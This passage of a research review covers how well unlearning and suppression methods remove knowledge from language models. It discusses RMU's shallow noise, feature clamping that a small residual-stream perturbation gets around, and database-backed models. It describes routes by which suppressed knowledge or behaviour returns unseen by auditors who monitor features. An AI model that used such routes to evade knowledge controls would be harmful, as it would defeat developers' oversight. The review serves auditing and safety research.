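After unlearning with RMU, a probe should often fail to find knowledge that can still be recovered from the model. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* explains that the method works mainly by adding noise to the residual stream whenever the unwanted subject comes up. When the researchers removed part of that noise, the model recovered much of the knowledge, though not all of it. The noise makes it hard for both a probe and the model's own later layers to extract an answer. Deeb and Roger had already noted that probes do badly on RMU models even though people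 can still get the information out of them.

That last point raises a problem for Dingeto's classification. Dingeto counts knowledge as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it out, and as erased if only changes to the weights can. By this rule, if a clever prompt can bring out an RMU model's knowledge, that knowledge is concealed, yet PIR would probably classify it as forgotten. Dingeto does not claim that the model could never relearn erased material.

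A low PIR score after unlearning is still useful to a developer worried about ordinary users, since it suggests that the model in its current state cannot easily use the knowledge. It is much less reassuring if the developer plans to publish the weights, because anyone could then retrain the model to try to recover the knowledge. A person who has asked for their personal data to be deleted may care about the weights for the same reason.

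Developers might eventually find methods that remove more. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* suggests that knowledge survives partly because existing methods don't edit the embedding table, which holds a vector for each input token, and it proposes editing that table as well. If every known recovery test failed after such an edit, there would be stronger reason to think the knowledge had been deleted, but a new test might still recover it.

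### Suppressing features doesn't close every route

Another way to suppress knowledge is to use a feature dictionary and hold the features for an unwanted subject at a fixed value, often zero, while the model runs. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2026) observe in *CRISP* that most methods of this kind make no lasting change to the model. The weights are untouched, so they still hold the knowledge. An auditor might hope that the knowledge can't affect the answers as long as the features stay fixed.

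Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) tested this in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*. One experiment used multiple-choice questions on a subject that the intervention was meant to suppress. They kept only questions that the original model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options, and found 91 cases in which setting the features to fixed values made the answer wrong. They then searched for a small change to the residual stream that would restore the correct answer without moving the suppressed features. They succeeded in 90 of the 91 cases, and the features did not move at all.

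This shows that a model can still give the correct answer while the relevant features are inactive. It is weaker evidence that the model knows the answer, because the search was designed to find a vector that produces the correct option. A similar search might push the model towards a wrong option just as easily, in which case the answer came from the search. Comparing the effort needed for right and wrong options would help to show whether the model knew the answer.

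In a separate experiment, Cui and colleagues suppressed a behaviour by fixing features across several layers, and again brought it back in nearly every case. Most of the effect came through the reconstruction error. Methods that fix features usually add this error back to avoid damaging the model, so they also pass along whatever it contains. An auditor who watched every feature in the dictionary could therefore have missed how the behaviour returned.

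Other methods use features to choose which weights to edit, so the change is permanent. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one method that reduced accuracy on a target concept to as little as 7.7%. The method was also up to 38% more robust than earlier ones to attempts to recover the concept.

### Keeping facts outside the weights

Deletion would be simpler if the facts had never entered the weights. *Limited-memory language models* learn during training to look facts up in an external database instead of memorising them, so deleting a fact means removing its entry.

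Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, checked whether this works in a model with 382 million parameters. They asked about each fact under three conditions. In the first, the database was complete. In the second, they deleted the fact, including versions under other names, but the model could still search the rest of the database. In the third, they also switched off the search, so a correct answer had to come from the weights.

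The model gave the deleted answer from its weights in about 13 of 12,228 tests (0.11%). With the complete database, it had answered between a third and a half of the questions correctly. The few leaks seemed to involve facts about very well-known subjects, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball.

With the search switched on, deleted answers came back more often. The rate was 0.7% for the database that the model's developers had released, and 13.6% for small databases that Raeesi and Roed had filled with related entries. In one case, they deleted the entry that gave Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, but the model took the answer from another entry that listed the city as the seat of the country's government. Someone who deleted the entry that gave Lumet as the director of 12 Angry Men would likewise have to find any entry that listed the film as his first feature.

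The 0.11% is the best result for deletion in any of these studies, but it comes from the weakest kind of test. Raeesi and Roed asked each question in six ways and scored only the model's answers. A model trained to look things up might fail to answer without its database even if its weights held some of the facts, and no one has used a probe or retraining to rule this out. The model is also tiny by current standards, and larger ones may pick up more facts from their training text even with a database.

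Some knowledge with harmful uses may also be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate the two cleanly. Anthropic raises this problem in describing GRAM, its experimental method for controlling access to knowledge that has both harmless and harmful uses. A database entry can record a film's director, but it often can't capture the skills and background knowledge that make a subject dangerous.
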